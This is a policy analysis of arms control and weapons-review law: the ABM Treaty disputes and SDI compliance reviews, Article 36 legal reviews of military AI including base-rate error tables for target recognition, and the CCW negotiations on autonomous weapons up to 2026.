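Defenders of the narrow reading replied that Article II first defines an ABM system by its function, countering strategic missiles, so the word "currently" introduces examples. Agreed Statement D also has a purpose under the narrow reading, because it stops either side from deploying a laser at a permitted land site without the other's consent. Eight members of the American negotiating team signed a letter rejecting Sofaer's view. Paul Nitze, by then an arms control adviser to Reagan, was the only senior negotiator to agree with him.

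The administration did not act on its new reading. According to a White House statement from the Reagan Library (1987), the president considered the broad reading "fully justified" but saw no need to restructure SDI "as long as it was adequately supported". Reagan was in effect offering to keep observing the narrow reading if Congress funded the programme.

### Nunn's review and the power of the purse

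Senators asked to see the negotiating record themselves. *Senate Has Stake in Reading of ABM Pact* (Frye, 1986) describes how Sam Nunn, a Democrat from Georgia, and three colleagues spent many months getting it from the administration. Nunn became chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1987 and published his findings that March, rejecting Sofaer's analysis.

The public record of 1972 weakened Sofaer's case the most. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had told the Senate in writing that the treaty banned the development and testing of space-based lasers. Senator James Buckley had voted against the treaty for that reason. Sofaer conceded that his review of the Senate record had been "incomplete", according to the Los Angeles Times article *ABM Review Wrong on All Counts, Nunn Says*.

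The secret record was less clear, and Nunn acknowledged "some ambiguities" in it. Senator Pete Wilson, a Republican who had spent six hours reading it, said American negotiators had sought the narrow reading, failed to get it and then told the Senate they had succeeded, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nunn Assails Administration on ABM Policy*. If he was right, the United States was observing a limit that the Soviet Union had never accepted. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the Soviet General Staff, had set out the narrow reading in *Pravda* in June 1985, four months before the American announcement, which would have made it hard for the Soviet Union to deny later that the limit applied to its own lasers.

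In a new 300-page study in May 1987, Sofaer argued that the treaty was ambiguous and that the Nixon administration had misled the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. This made the dispute about lasers a constitutional one, because senators' consent to a treaty would mean much less if a president could disregard what an earlier administration had told them about it.

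Congress settled the practical question through its control of funding. Nunn and Senator Carl Levin proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that barred SDI tests beyond the narrow reading of the treaty. Republicans held up the bill for months. They gave way after Nunn threatened to block a vote on Robert Bork, Reagan's nominee for the Supreme Court, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Nunn's shadow looms over Reagan arms plans*. Congress passed a modified version of the amendment in late 1987 and renewed similar limits in the following years.

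When the Senate approved the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles in May 1988, it protected its role by adding a condition that presidents must keep to the interpretation they had shared with the Senate. According to the Foreign Service Journal (2012), senators demanded the treaty's entire negotiating record, a huge compilation that the writer doubted any senator read.

President George H. W. Bush reaffirmed the broad reading in 1989 but did not conduct tests that went beyond the narrow one. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. For most of the dispute, the United States kept to the narrow reading because Congress would not fund tests that violated it, even though the executive branch claimed a legal right to conduct them.

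### The Pentagon's compliance review

The Defense Department itself applied the narrow reading to each planned experiment, sorting permitted work into three categories. The first was laboratory research. The second was field testing of devices that were not ABM components, because they could not do the job of an interceptor, launcher or radar, or take part in an attack on a strategic missile. The third was testing of real ABM components at fixed sites on agreed ranges.

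Most disputes concerned the second category. The treaty allowed "adjuncts", devices that helped an ABM component without replacing it. An engineer who wanted to test a sensor in the air therefore had a reason to show that it was not good enough to replace a radar.

### How the treaty changed the Delta 180 experiment

In November 1984 SDI officials asked the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University to design a space test related to destroying a missile while its engine was still firing. According to Coughlin, Crawford and colleagues, in *Strategic Defense Initiative*, the officials required only that the test comply with the treaty, involve attacking the target from above and take place within two years.

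The engineers at first planned to shoot at a separately launched rocket, perhaps a Minuteman or Poseidon nuclear missile. Early in 1985 they met legal and political staff from the Defense and State departments and learned that such a target would have to fly from one of the two American test ranges, Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific or White Sands in New Mexico. Kwajalein's launch facilities had been dismantled after an earlier programme, and restoring them would have taken too much time and money. A target launched from anywhere else could not be an intercontinental missile, contain parts of one or fly like one.

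Michael Griffin, the systems engineer, realized that the second stage of the Delta rocket carrying the experiment into orbit could also serve as the target. The stage was a NASA design, not part of a missile, and it could restart its engine, so it could move away after releasing the interceptor. At a review on 20 February 1985, SDI officials chose the laboratory's plan. Most of the rival proposals did not comply with the treaty.

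The experiment, Delta 180, flew on 5 September 1986. The target and the interceptor started their engines 220 km apart, flew towards each other and collided at 2.9 km per second.

Nitze's *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* gave Secretary of State George Shultz the reasons for treating the test as outside the treaty. The interceptor's closing speed would be under 3 km per second, too slow to use against a ballistic missile warhead. The experiment could not work without the beacon and large radar reflector on the target, and the target was not to stray more than one degree from a straight line.

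The treaty therefore kept the programme from testing against a real missile, at a realistic speed or against an uncooperative opponent. The engineers still achieved their main aim of learning how to guide an interceptor towards an accelerating object in space. SDI's director compared the target to the upper stage of a Soviet missile under power, which made the test sound much like a banned one, and the Soviet Union reportedly complained.

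Because of the restrictions, the engineers replaced the missile target with an orbiting spacecraft and, as a side effect, demonstrated much of what an anti-satellite weapon needs. The Secure World Foundation calls Delta 180 the only known American test in which one orbiting craft intercepted another. Nitze had warned Shultz that legislators opposed to anti-satellite tests might take an interest in the test, although the law then in force covered only a different weapon.

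### Who judged compliance

Lawyers and diplomats influenced Delta 180 early, when a change of target was still cheap. Later reviews relied on finer distinctions:

- Zenith Star was a planned laser in orbit that would fire at accelerating rockets. The department argued that the rockets would accelerate downwards, unlike attacking missiles, and that the laser's batteries would need a day's recharging after half an hour.
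- The Airborne Optical Adjunct was an infrared telescope in a Boeing 767. The department argued that it could assist a ground radar but not replace one, as its name implied.
- Brilliant Pebbles were small interceptors designed to orbit the Earth. In tests, a rocket would throw them up from the ground and they would fall back without entering orbit, so in the department's view they were not "space-based".

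The argument about Brilliant Pebbles fits the ordinary meaning of the treaty's words but defeats much of their purpose. The Zenith Star argument is weaker. A laser that can destroy one missile does an interceptor's job even if it must then recharge for a day, and another country could not check its batteries by satellite. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1989) reported that the department had found Zenith Star compliant with the narrow reading. Cost and delay, rather than the treaty, kept the laser from ever flying.

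The reviewers had little independence. The under secretary of defense for acquisition was responsible for both buying weapons and ensuring that programmes complied with the treaty, with advice from the department's own lawyers. The reviewers made most of their judgements in secret and did not consult the Soviet Union. The treaty's joint forum for disputes, the Standing Consultative Commission, met in private and could settle only what both governments agreed on.

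Congress was the strongest outside check because it could refuse to fund a test even if the Defense Department considered it lawful, but it could not easily examine technical claims about batteries or telescopes. In 1988 Brent Scowcroft, who later became the first President Bush's national security adviser, suggested that officials ask whether they would object if the Soviet Union did the same test. They would almost certainly have objected to a Soviet version of Zenith Star.

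Agreed numerical limits would have left less to the reviewers' discretion. The FAS reported that in April 1987 the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed that experts from both countries draw up a list of devices that neither country would be allowed to put into space. Nitze expressed interest, but the administration stayed committed to the broad reading and the talks produced no list.

### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

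The Soviet Union committed the clearest breach of the treaty. In mid-1983 American intelligence found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 740 km from the nearest border. The treaty allowed new early warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards. A radar deep inside the country could help direct interceptors over Soviet territory. Radars of this size also took so long to build that their construction would give the other side years of warning of such a defence.

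Soviet officials claimed that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted. American analysts did not believe them, because the radar resembled other Soviet early warning radars and covered a gap between them. In September 1987 the Soviet Union let a group from the US Congress visit. The group found that the radar had ordinary windows and relied on outside power, a poor design for a radar supposed to manage a nuclear battle. It seemed to be an early warning radar, built where the treaty forbade one because one or two legal radars in the far north-east would have cost much more.

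Gorbachev halted construction of the radar in October 1987. Two years later the Soviet Union agreed to dismantle it without conditions, and Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted to the Soviet parliament that the radar violated the treaty.

The case supports basing treaty limits on features that other countries can observe. Once the United States had shown that this was an early warning radar far from the border, it did not have to prove what the radar was for. But the Soviet Union admitted the violation only six years after the radar was detected, and its policy changed only after a new leader wanted better relations. Soviet officials later claimed that senior leaders had approved the radar without fully understanding the legal consequences. The Soviet military apparently made such decisions with little civilian advice. The Pentagon's review was partial and secretive, but it required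 engineers to consult someone familiar with the treaty.

### The American withdrawal

Either country could leave the treaty on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. According to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001 and the United States left on 13 June 2002.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed testing at fixed land sites, so American engineers could lawfully develop a ground-based national defence but not deploy it. According to a statement in *Senate Hearing 105-199*, the Clinton administration was saying by 1997 that development would comply with the treaty but that the deployed system might require changes to it.

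Bush argued that the Cold War was over and that the new danger was a small attack by a state such as North Korea, which might not respond to deterrence as the Soviet Union had. Even a modest defence might stop a handful of missiles. Dawn's *The ABM Treaty* explained that the Bush administration believed Article V was preventing it from developing effective defences against such states.

Opponents replied that Russia and China would judge an American defence by what it could become, and would improve their own missiles in response. They also thought the United States could have negotiated an amendment to allow a limited defence, or continued testing on land while it tried to negotiate one.

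Events have partly supported both sides. The immediate arms race that critics feared did not follow, since the two presidents had signed a treaty reducing deployed warheads weeks before the withdrawal took effect. North Korea tested intercontinental missiles in 2017. But Russia abandoned the START II arms reduction treaty the day after the American exit. In 2018 President Vladimir Putin presented new nuclear weapons as a response to American missile defences, though Russia might have built some of them anyway.

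The exit also showed that Congress had less legal control over a president leaving the treaty than over one reinterpreting it. The Senate had insisted that a president could not change a treaty's meaning alone, but Bush ended the treaty without asking for the Senate's consent. Members of the House of Representatives sued, and a federal judge dismissed the case in *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002).

### Looking for a visible line in AI

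Smith's line was practical because a weapon meant for space eventually had to be taken outside, where satellites could detect it. Much military AI can stay indoors. An army could train a targeting program in a data centre, test it there against simulated tanks and then use the same computers to direct a fleet of drones, and satellite images of the data centre would look the same throughout.

For military AI, the nearest equivalent to a field test is the first time software controls a weapon outdoors. Satellite images might reveal a large drone trial but would not show whether people or software had chosen the targets. A treaty could partly avoid this problem by copying the ABM Treaty's rule on test ranges and confining trials of large armed drone swarms to declared sites. Observers who found a trial elsewhere would then have evidence of a breach without examining the code, much as the location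 of the Krasnoyarsk radar mattered more than its stated purpose. The parties would have to agree in advance on how many drones make a swarm, the kind of number that Gorbachev's experts never got to discuss.

States could also draw the line between the network where engineers develop a program and the one through which it can send orders to weapons. If they kept the two networks physically separate, moving a program from the first to the second would correspond to taking a prototype out of the laboratory. Outsiders could check the separation only with on-site inspection or trustworthy records. Armies would also resist it, because they want to retrain models quickly on battlefield data.

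Very large data centres are visible. Like the Soviet radars, they take a long time to build and need a great deal of power, which is part of the case for compute thresholds. But an outsider can't tell from seeing one whether its operators are training a weapon or a chatbot.

A treaty on military AI would also face the adjunct problem. A program that ranks targets for an officer to approve is formally an aid to human judgement, even if she approves each one in two seconds. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already exempts such planning programs from senior review. A treaty with the same exemption would encourage engineers to keep an officer in the process for legal reasons, whether or not she had time to think.

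For cyber weapons, there may be no visible line. A team can build a copy of an enemy's network in its own data centre and practise attacking it there, so outsiders might be unable to detect anything before the real attack.

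## Legal reviews of new weapons

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not restrict laboratory work because neither country could see the other's. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that adds to the Geneva Conventions on the conduct of war, applies from the first study of a new weapon, but it relies on each state to determine for itself whether international law would forbid its forces to use the weapon. This assessment, called a weapons review, deals mainly with unlawful attacks, which safety regulators mostly leave out.

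### When a state must review a weapon

The duty covers the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of any new weapon, means or method of warfare. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, writes that study can begin as early as a university project funded by a defence ministry, although a review at that point can be brief. Buchan says reviewers should look more closely once development begins, and again before the weapon enters service.

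An army that buys a finished weapon must do its own review, even if the seller or another government has already done one. The seller may exaggerate the weapon's accuracy, and the buyer may plan to use it differently. If an army wanted to buy the mountain rescue program from the earlier example and use it to find targets, it would have to review the program first, even though the EU's AI Act would not cover that use.

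A company that develops a weapon with its own money has no duty under Article 36. A state's duty begins when it examines the weapon, for example to decide whether to license its export.

### The questions reviewers ask

Reviewers start with the rules that ban or restrict particular weapons, such as poison gas. If none applies, they turn to the general rules. For example, a weapon must not cause unnecessary suffering, and forces must be able to direct it at a specific military target. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use and ignore possible misuse, so a rifle is lawful even though a soldier could shoot a prisoner with it.

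Article 36 requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances", so reviewers often approve a weapon only under certain conditions. Buchan suggests that a reviewer could approve an autonomous incendiary weapon for attacks on empty vehicles and buildings but not on people.

Some rules depend on facts that only a commander will have. Under the principle of proportionality, forces must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A ministry lawyer reviewing a weapon years before anyone has chosen a target cannot weigh that harm against that advantage, but she can check whether the weapon makes the rule harder to follow, and write instructions for commanders. Buchan gives the example of an uncrewed vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately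 at low speed in good weather, but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

Lawyers disagree about whether reviewers must also apply the Martens Clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" in cases that no treaty covers. If reviewers must apply it, the clause could count heavily against a machine that chooses whom to kill. Buchan thinks states use the clause only to interpret other rules. On his view, an autonomous weapon could pass its review no matter how repugnant the public found it, and ethical objections would belong in a separate process, such as the one in Britain's JSP 936.

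### Who carries out the reviews

Article 36 does not specify who should conduct the review. A state can use a permanent committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field would have the expertise to review AI.

In Britain, military lawyers at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a Ministry of Defence think tank, have traditionally carried out the legal reviews. According to a 2016 ministry document that Buchan quotes, "any change" in a system's use or capability leads to a further review.

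The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, and it denies that Article 36 binds states outside the treaty. It reviews weapons as a matter of policy, usually through the legal branch of the service that wants the weapon. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE, quotes an American statement that describes two stages of review. Lawyers first ask whether the law of war prohibits the weapon altogether, and later review each operation that uses it.

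**Australia.** The government published a guide to its reviews in April 2024. Internal rules released by the Department of Defence require staff to involve the department's lawyers at every formal decision point. Under these rules, a new or "materially modified" weapon cannot enter service without a review. The lawyers can approve a weapon subject to "employment considerations", which set out how commanders should use it.

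In all three countries, the reviewers belong to the organisation that wants the weapon. They are usually outside the project team, so they provide a second line of defence, but none of the countries has an independent regulator for these reviews.

### How many states hold reviews

By 2006, only nine states had confirmed to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) that they had a procedure for reviewing new weapons. Later estimates ranged from 15 to 20. In *International Law and Weapons Review*, Jevglevskaja found at least 20, but two of these, the United States and Israel, are not parties to Additional Protocol I. Several others, including Russia, had simply told diplomatic meetings that they complied. The protocol had 174 parties at the time, so on her count roughly one in ten was known to meet the obligation to hold reviews.

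There has been little sign of improvement since then. Buchan wrote in 2026 that fewer than 20 countries were known to carry out reviews, but his figure comes from *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article in The Strategist. Some states may rely on their allies' reviews, although the ICRC's guide says buyers are not allowed to.

Published results are even rarer. A few governments have described their methods, as Denmark did when it released its regulation in 2018, but most keep the reviews themselves secret. Some reviews of simple weapons have been published, such as one of a combat shotgun that an American military law journal printed in 1997. No international body collects the results, so outsiders cannot tell how often a review has stopped or changed a weapon.

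### Why accuracy depends on the setting

A reviewer can learn much of what she needs to know about a new bullet from ballistic tests, because it will do similar damage wherever soldiers fire it. But the reliability of a program that recognises targets depends heavily on what else is in view.

Suppose an army wants software that finds enemy armoured vehicles in drone footage. In tests, the software flags 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 2% of other objects, such as lorries and tractors. If p is the share of objects that are targets, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.95p ÷ (0.95p + 0.02(1 − p)). The table shows the expected results for 10,000 objects in three settings.

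| Targets among the objects | Right alerts | Wrong alerts | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in two | 4,750 | 100 | 98% |
| One in 100 | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| One in 1,000 | About 10 | About 200 | 5% |

The software's error rates are the same in every row. If the developer tested it on a range where half the vehicles were tanks, the developer could honestly report that 98% of its alerts were right. But in a town where one vehicle in a hundred is a target, about two alerts in three would be wrong.

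Better detection would barely help in the town. Even if the software found every target, only 34% of its alerts would be right. To raise that to 90%, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 2% to about 0.1%.

The town could also have vehicles that were not represented in the software's training data. If the software wrongly flagged 5% of them, only 16% of its alerts would be correct. An enemy might deliberately increase the error rate. Buchan describes attacks that alter an object's appearance so that a recogniser mistakes a school bus for a military transport.

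International law sets no minimum accuracy, so a figure of 32% does not make the software unlawful. If analysts have time to check each alert against other evidence, the software may be useful for narrowing a search. But if each alert launches a missile, about two missiles in three will be aimed at something that is not a target. A reviewer could hardly conclude that forces can direct such a weapon at military targets.

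An approval "for use against armoured vehicles" would cover both the range and the town. A useful approval would specify the terrain, weather and civilian traffic in which the software may operate, and what a person must do before acting on an alert. It could also set a minimum for the share of objects that are targets. At least 90% of this software's alerts are right only where about one object in six or more is a target. Intelligence staff could estimate that share before a mission.

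Commanders then need orders that keep the software within those conditions. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, suggest using rules of engagement, which tell troops when they may use force. The rules could confine an AI weapon to a defined area, or require it to check in with a person after a set time.

### When an update needs a new review

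Article 36 covers only "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about when an update makes an old weapon new. Buchan's test is whether the change is material. Under this test, a state would not need to review a drone it made lighter to save fuel, but it would need to review a program that defends its own networks if it modified the program to pursue attackers into their networks. Buchan rejects the idea that states must review AI continuously throughout its life.

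Australia's guide says that reviews of autonomous weapons should continue while the weapons are in service. Assaad and Dorsey (2025) also argue in *Designing Lawful Military AI* that one review before deployment is no longer enough, because models can change afterwards.

Retraining is a difficult case for Buchan's test, because engineers can change a model's behaviour without giving it a new function. Suppose they retrain the recogniser so that it finds 97% of targets but wrongly flags 3% of other objects. On the test range, the share of correct alerts falls only from 98% to 97%. In the town, it falls from 32% to 25%, and wrong alerts rise from 198 to 297 per 10,000 objects. The engineers could truthfully say that the update improves detection, and a test on the range would give a reviewer little reason to object.

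In practice the two views are closer than they sound, because nobody can tell whether retraining has made a material difference without testing the new model. Engineers could test every update in each approved setting and send it to the lawyers only when it breaches a limit written into the approval. Reasonable triggers for a new review would include:

- more false alarms or missed targets than the approval allows in any approved setting
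- a new kind of target or a new setting
- a larger role for the software, such as launching attacks it previously only suggested
- evidence that an enemy has learned to deceive it
- a change in the state's legal obligations, such as joining a new treaty.

This would spare lawyers from reviewing hundreds of minor updates. It would not work for a model that keeps learning in the field, so the reviewer could require engineers to turn off learning before deployment, as the Military Aviation Authority recommends for early uses of AI in aircraft.

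A weapon can also need a new review even if its software has not changed. Assaad and Dorsey describe how the US military's Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and operators later used it for targeting after experimenting with it. An earlier approval for video analysis would not have covered that use. A rule that requires a new review only when the software version changes would miss this, so operators also need to report how they use a system.

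### Decision-support software

A program that recommends targets does not fire anything, so a state may decide it is not a weapon. Lawyers generally define a weapon as an instrument that forces can use to carry out attacks. Many states also review the whole weapon system, including any part essential to the attack. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, treat a targeting sensor built into a missile system as part of what they must review.

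Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare. A common definition includes equipment that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of a force. Buchan concludes that a program that helps choose targets meets this definition, even if a person makes the final decision, but a program that only helps a ship navigate does not.

Buchan applies his definition to software that Israel used in Gaza. Drawing on press reports, he describes a program called Lavender, which marks people as suspected members of armed groups. Analysts check its suggestions, and senior intelligence officers choose the targets. Another program, Where's Daddy?, tracks those people to their homes. The Israeli military has disputed parts of the reporting and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. Under Buchan's definition, even a database would need a review if officers used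 it to select targets.

United States policy is narrower and requires reviews of weapons and weapon systems but not of other means of warfare. A planning program on a separate computer could therefore avoid legal review as well as the senior review under Directive 3000.09. Lawyers would still examine each operation, but they would advise only on that attack and might never see how often the program had been wrong.

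Buchan's reading is better, because a faulty list can lead an officer to bomb the wrong house, just as a faulty missile can hit it. But reviewing these programs would not solve the whole problem. Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender could in principle pass a formal review, and that the danger comes more from how forces use it, especially how quickly it produces targets and how many it produces.

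A review could address part of this danger by setting conditions on a weapon's use. For Where's Daddy?, Buchan would warn commanders that attacks on homes risk excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate of the harm before each attack. A reviewer could also limit how many suggestions an officer may handle in an hour, but a commander would be under pressure to ignore that limit during a major offensive.

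### A duty without an outside check

A state that never reviews its weapons breaches Article 36. However, the campaign group Article 36 (2016), named after the provision, points out that no international body checks compliance and that states need not share their reviews. According to the ICRC's commentary, other parties to the treaty may ask a state about its procedures. They have no right to see what its lawyers concluded about a particular weapon.

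An honest reviewer can still approve a bad weapon if the evidence is poor. Most military lawyers cannot test a model themselves, so they depend on engineers who may work for the project or its supplier. Buchan warns that good results from a model nobody can explain may be "more luck than judgement". If doubts remain, he would restrict the weapon to defensive use, predictable surroundings or direct human control, and refuse approval if that was not enough. But a reviewer can only restrict a weapon because of a weakness she knows about. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum gives lawyers 10 days, which is long enough to read a test report but probably too short to commission another test.

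Governments give military advantage and national security as the main reasons for secrecy. If an army published the recogniser's error rates, an enemy could learn which vehicles it confuses and paint its tanks to match. Suppliers also want to protect trade secrets. Lawyers may write less frankly if they expect an enemy, or the family of someone killed by the weapon, to read their advice.

These are good reasons to keep detailed test results secret, but they do not justify hiding the procedure. A government could also publish how many weapons it reviewed each year and how many it rejected or restricted, without naming them. Outsiders could then at least see whether the lawyers ever refused to approve a weapon.

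Jevglevskaja lists India as sceptical of national weapons reviews in general, and China and Brazil as sceptical of their usefulness for autonomous weapons. At a 2016 meeting, some delegations saw limited value in reviews without common international standards. Without them, one country could approve the recogniser for use in towns while another rejected it on the same evidence.

Work on shared standards has been voluntary so far. At a meeting that Australia organised in Geneva in March 2025, government experts described how their countries review autonomous weapons, according to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). Such exchanges help reviewers learn from one another, but they do not oblige a government without a review procedure to adopt one. States are separately negotiating over whether a new treaty should limit autonomous weapons.

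Other proposals would use procurement to improve the evidence. In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Goussac and Boulanin say that states need to be able to test suppliers' claims independently. They also want governments to publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. Assaad and Dorsey would make companies show that a system complies with the law before an army buys it. Persi Paoli and Afina suggest standard certificates for the safety and reliability of military AI, modelled on existing military standards for software.

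Independent testing would improve reviews more than publication would, and governments have less reason to refuse it. Testers with security clearance could try the recogniser in several settings and send the results straight to the lawyers, without revealing anything to an enemy. In the United States, the operational test director's office could do this if it regained enough staff. In Britain, the work would suit the shared group of AI specialists that the Defence Safety Authority could set up. The testers would need the right to choose the test conditions, because a developer who chose them could still report 98% by using the range with equal numbers of tanks and lorries.

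## Negotiating limits on autonomous weapons and military AI

Article 36 leaves each state to judge its own weapons, and only about 20 states are known to do so. Since 2014 governments have also discussed common limits on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). In November 2026 CCW members gave themselves two more years to develop an "instrument", a diplomatic term for an agreed text of any kind, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

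### The convention and its consensus rule

The CCW is a 1980 framework treaty with separate protocols on fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and munitions left unexploded after a war. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols and may refuse the rest. The treaty has no inspectorate. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel.

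The parties decide by consensus, so a proposal fails if any of them objects. This keeps the states with the most advanced weapons in the negotiations, and a rule they accept is more likely to affect what they build. But Human Rights Watch (2025) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using the consensus requirement to block negotiations on a binding treaty about autonomous weapons.

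### The ban on blinding lasers

The parties have banned one weapon before armies used it widely. Protocol IV, which they adopted in October 1995, forbids using or transferring laser weapons specifically designed to blind people permanently.

Several things made this ban easier to agree on than one on autonomous weapons. Armies gave up little, because they had other ways to stop enemy soldiers and could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide bombs. The protocol doesn't cover blindness that these lasers cause incidentally. Governments also feared for their own troops. A Chinese company was already offering a portable blinding laser for sale, and a cheap weapon of that kind could have left thousands of veterans blind. The Pentagon, which had been developing its own lasers, renounced deliberate blinding a few weeks before the vote.

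The harm was also easy to define. The protocol defines blindness as vision worse than 20/200 in both eyes on an ordinary eye test, which means seeing less at 20 feet than a healthy eye sees at 200. No such test exists for human control. Engineers can also add autonomy to almost any weapon, and many armies want it because jamming can cut the link between a drone and its pilot.

Even this success is limited. Protocol IV does not ban the development, production or possession of blinding lasers, and nobody inspects for them.

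### The talks up to 2025

The parties held informal meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016 and then set up a group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles, including that humans must remain responsible for decisions on using these weapons. At a review conference in 2021, they could not agree to negotiate a treaty. In 2023 they told the experts to write "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its legal nature.

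The experts spent much of their time on definitions. They argued for a decade about whether to keep the word "lethal", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. China, India, Israel, Russia and the United States were among those who wanted to keep it because it was in the group's mandate. Brazil, Switzerland and others objected that the law of war does not distinguish between weapons by how deadly they are.

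Supporters of a treaty meanwhile turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against and 15 abstentions. Officials from 96 countries attended the resulting meeting in New York in May 2025. Such resolutions show how much support a treaty has, but they do not oblige the CCW's members to negotiate one.

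### What the experts agreed in September 2026

On 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its elements by consensus. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented them four days later at the preparatory meeting for the next review conference. An automatic transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records his summary and other governments' replies.

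The elements begin with a definition. The expert group's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, described a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record on the group's last day that delegates should read the final version as referring to what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A drone that can choose and attack targets by itself is therefore covered even if its makers expected a pilot to choose them.

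Delegates also had to distinguish autonomous weapons from ordinary guided ones, which attack a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained that the people planning the attack must have identified that group themselves, for example as a particular formation. A weapon that finds its own targets within a class, such as tanks in general, is autonomous. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 makes nearly the same distinction, and the American delegate praised the definition as one of the group's two main advances.

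The Chemical Weapons Convention defines a weapon by its purpose rather than its capability. A capability test suits machines better, because engineers can test a drone on a range but cannot observe its maker's intentions. However, a software update can quickly add the capability to a drone that has already passed the test.

### What a weapons programme would have to do

The most detailed public account of the requirements is the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), which describes the draft of July 2026. Suppose an army has built a drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks them without asking anyone. Under that draft and the group's earlier conclusions, the army would have several things to do before deploying it:

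- **Legal review.** Its lawyers would have to review the drone. Türkiye, which has not joined Additional Protocol I, insisted that each state would do this only according to its own obligations.
- **Predictable effects.** The army could not use the drone if it was unable to anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as the law of war requires. It would need to know, for example, what the drone does when it detects a civilian airport's radar.
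- **Testing.** Engineers would have to test the drone in realistic and varied conditions and show that it finds, selects and attacks targets reliably. The draft also called for traceability and explainability, which would help investigators reconstruct why the drone attacked.
- **Human judgement and control.** The draft required both and listed four practical measures for achieving them.
- **Training.** The group's 2023 report had already said that states should, where necessary, train operators and limit a weapon's targets, area and operating time.

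A programme that followed Britain's JSP 936 or the Pentagon's directive would already meet most of these requirements. They would matter more in the many countries that have no such policy.

Negotiators then weakened the draft. The UN's disarmament office lists a revised version dated 3 September, one day before adoption (UNODA, 2026). Austria complained that a few delegations had brought "partly fundamental changes" at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the final text lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France listed other gaps, including reviews of modified weapons, limits on a system's ability to change its own mission, and technical details of testing.

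The loss of reviews for modified weapons is serious for any software that engineers retrain. The American delegate also said the group had run out of time on this subject.

The remaining text has no legal force by itself. Several paragraphs use the word "must", but Türkiye said for the record that these paragraphs only restate duties a state already has. It also said that the references to human control do not require constant direct control over a weapon.

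### What the elements leave out

In den Bosch's summary mentions no declarations, inspections or other means for one state to check another. According to the transcript, the French delegate included "verification measures" in her country's list of the contents, but she probably meant the checks that states make on their own weapons. If an army claimed to have tested its radar-hunting drone in a city, other governments would have to take its word for it.

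The elements also do not stop a state from developing any particular weapon. The July draft prohibited the use of unpredictable weapons but not their development. It had no ban on developing or using weapons that target people, which the ICRC wanted to add. India warned against impeding legitimate research, and Türkiye said that nothing in the report should restrict research or require anyone to share source code or training data.

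The definition excludes AI that is not part of a weapon. A program like Lavender only suggests targets, so an army could avoid the rules by having an officer approve each attack. The definition also excludes warning systems that might lead a government to start a war by mistake.

### The Review Conference

By September 2025, 42 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft. By August 2026 more than 70 had, including 66 parties to the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition that campaigns for a treaty. In October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a resolution calling for the negotiation of an instrument. The ICRC, quoted by the Turkish broadcaster Anews, said 163 states supported that call.

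Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* also counts supporters at the Review Conference in Geneva that November. The gap between 163 and 98 suggests that many governments will vote for a general call in New York without pressing for a binding text in Geneva. Some of the 163 may also not belong to the CCW, which could explain part of the gap.

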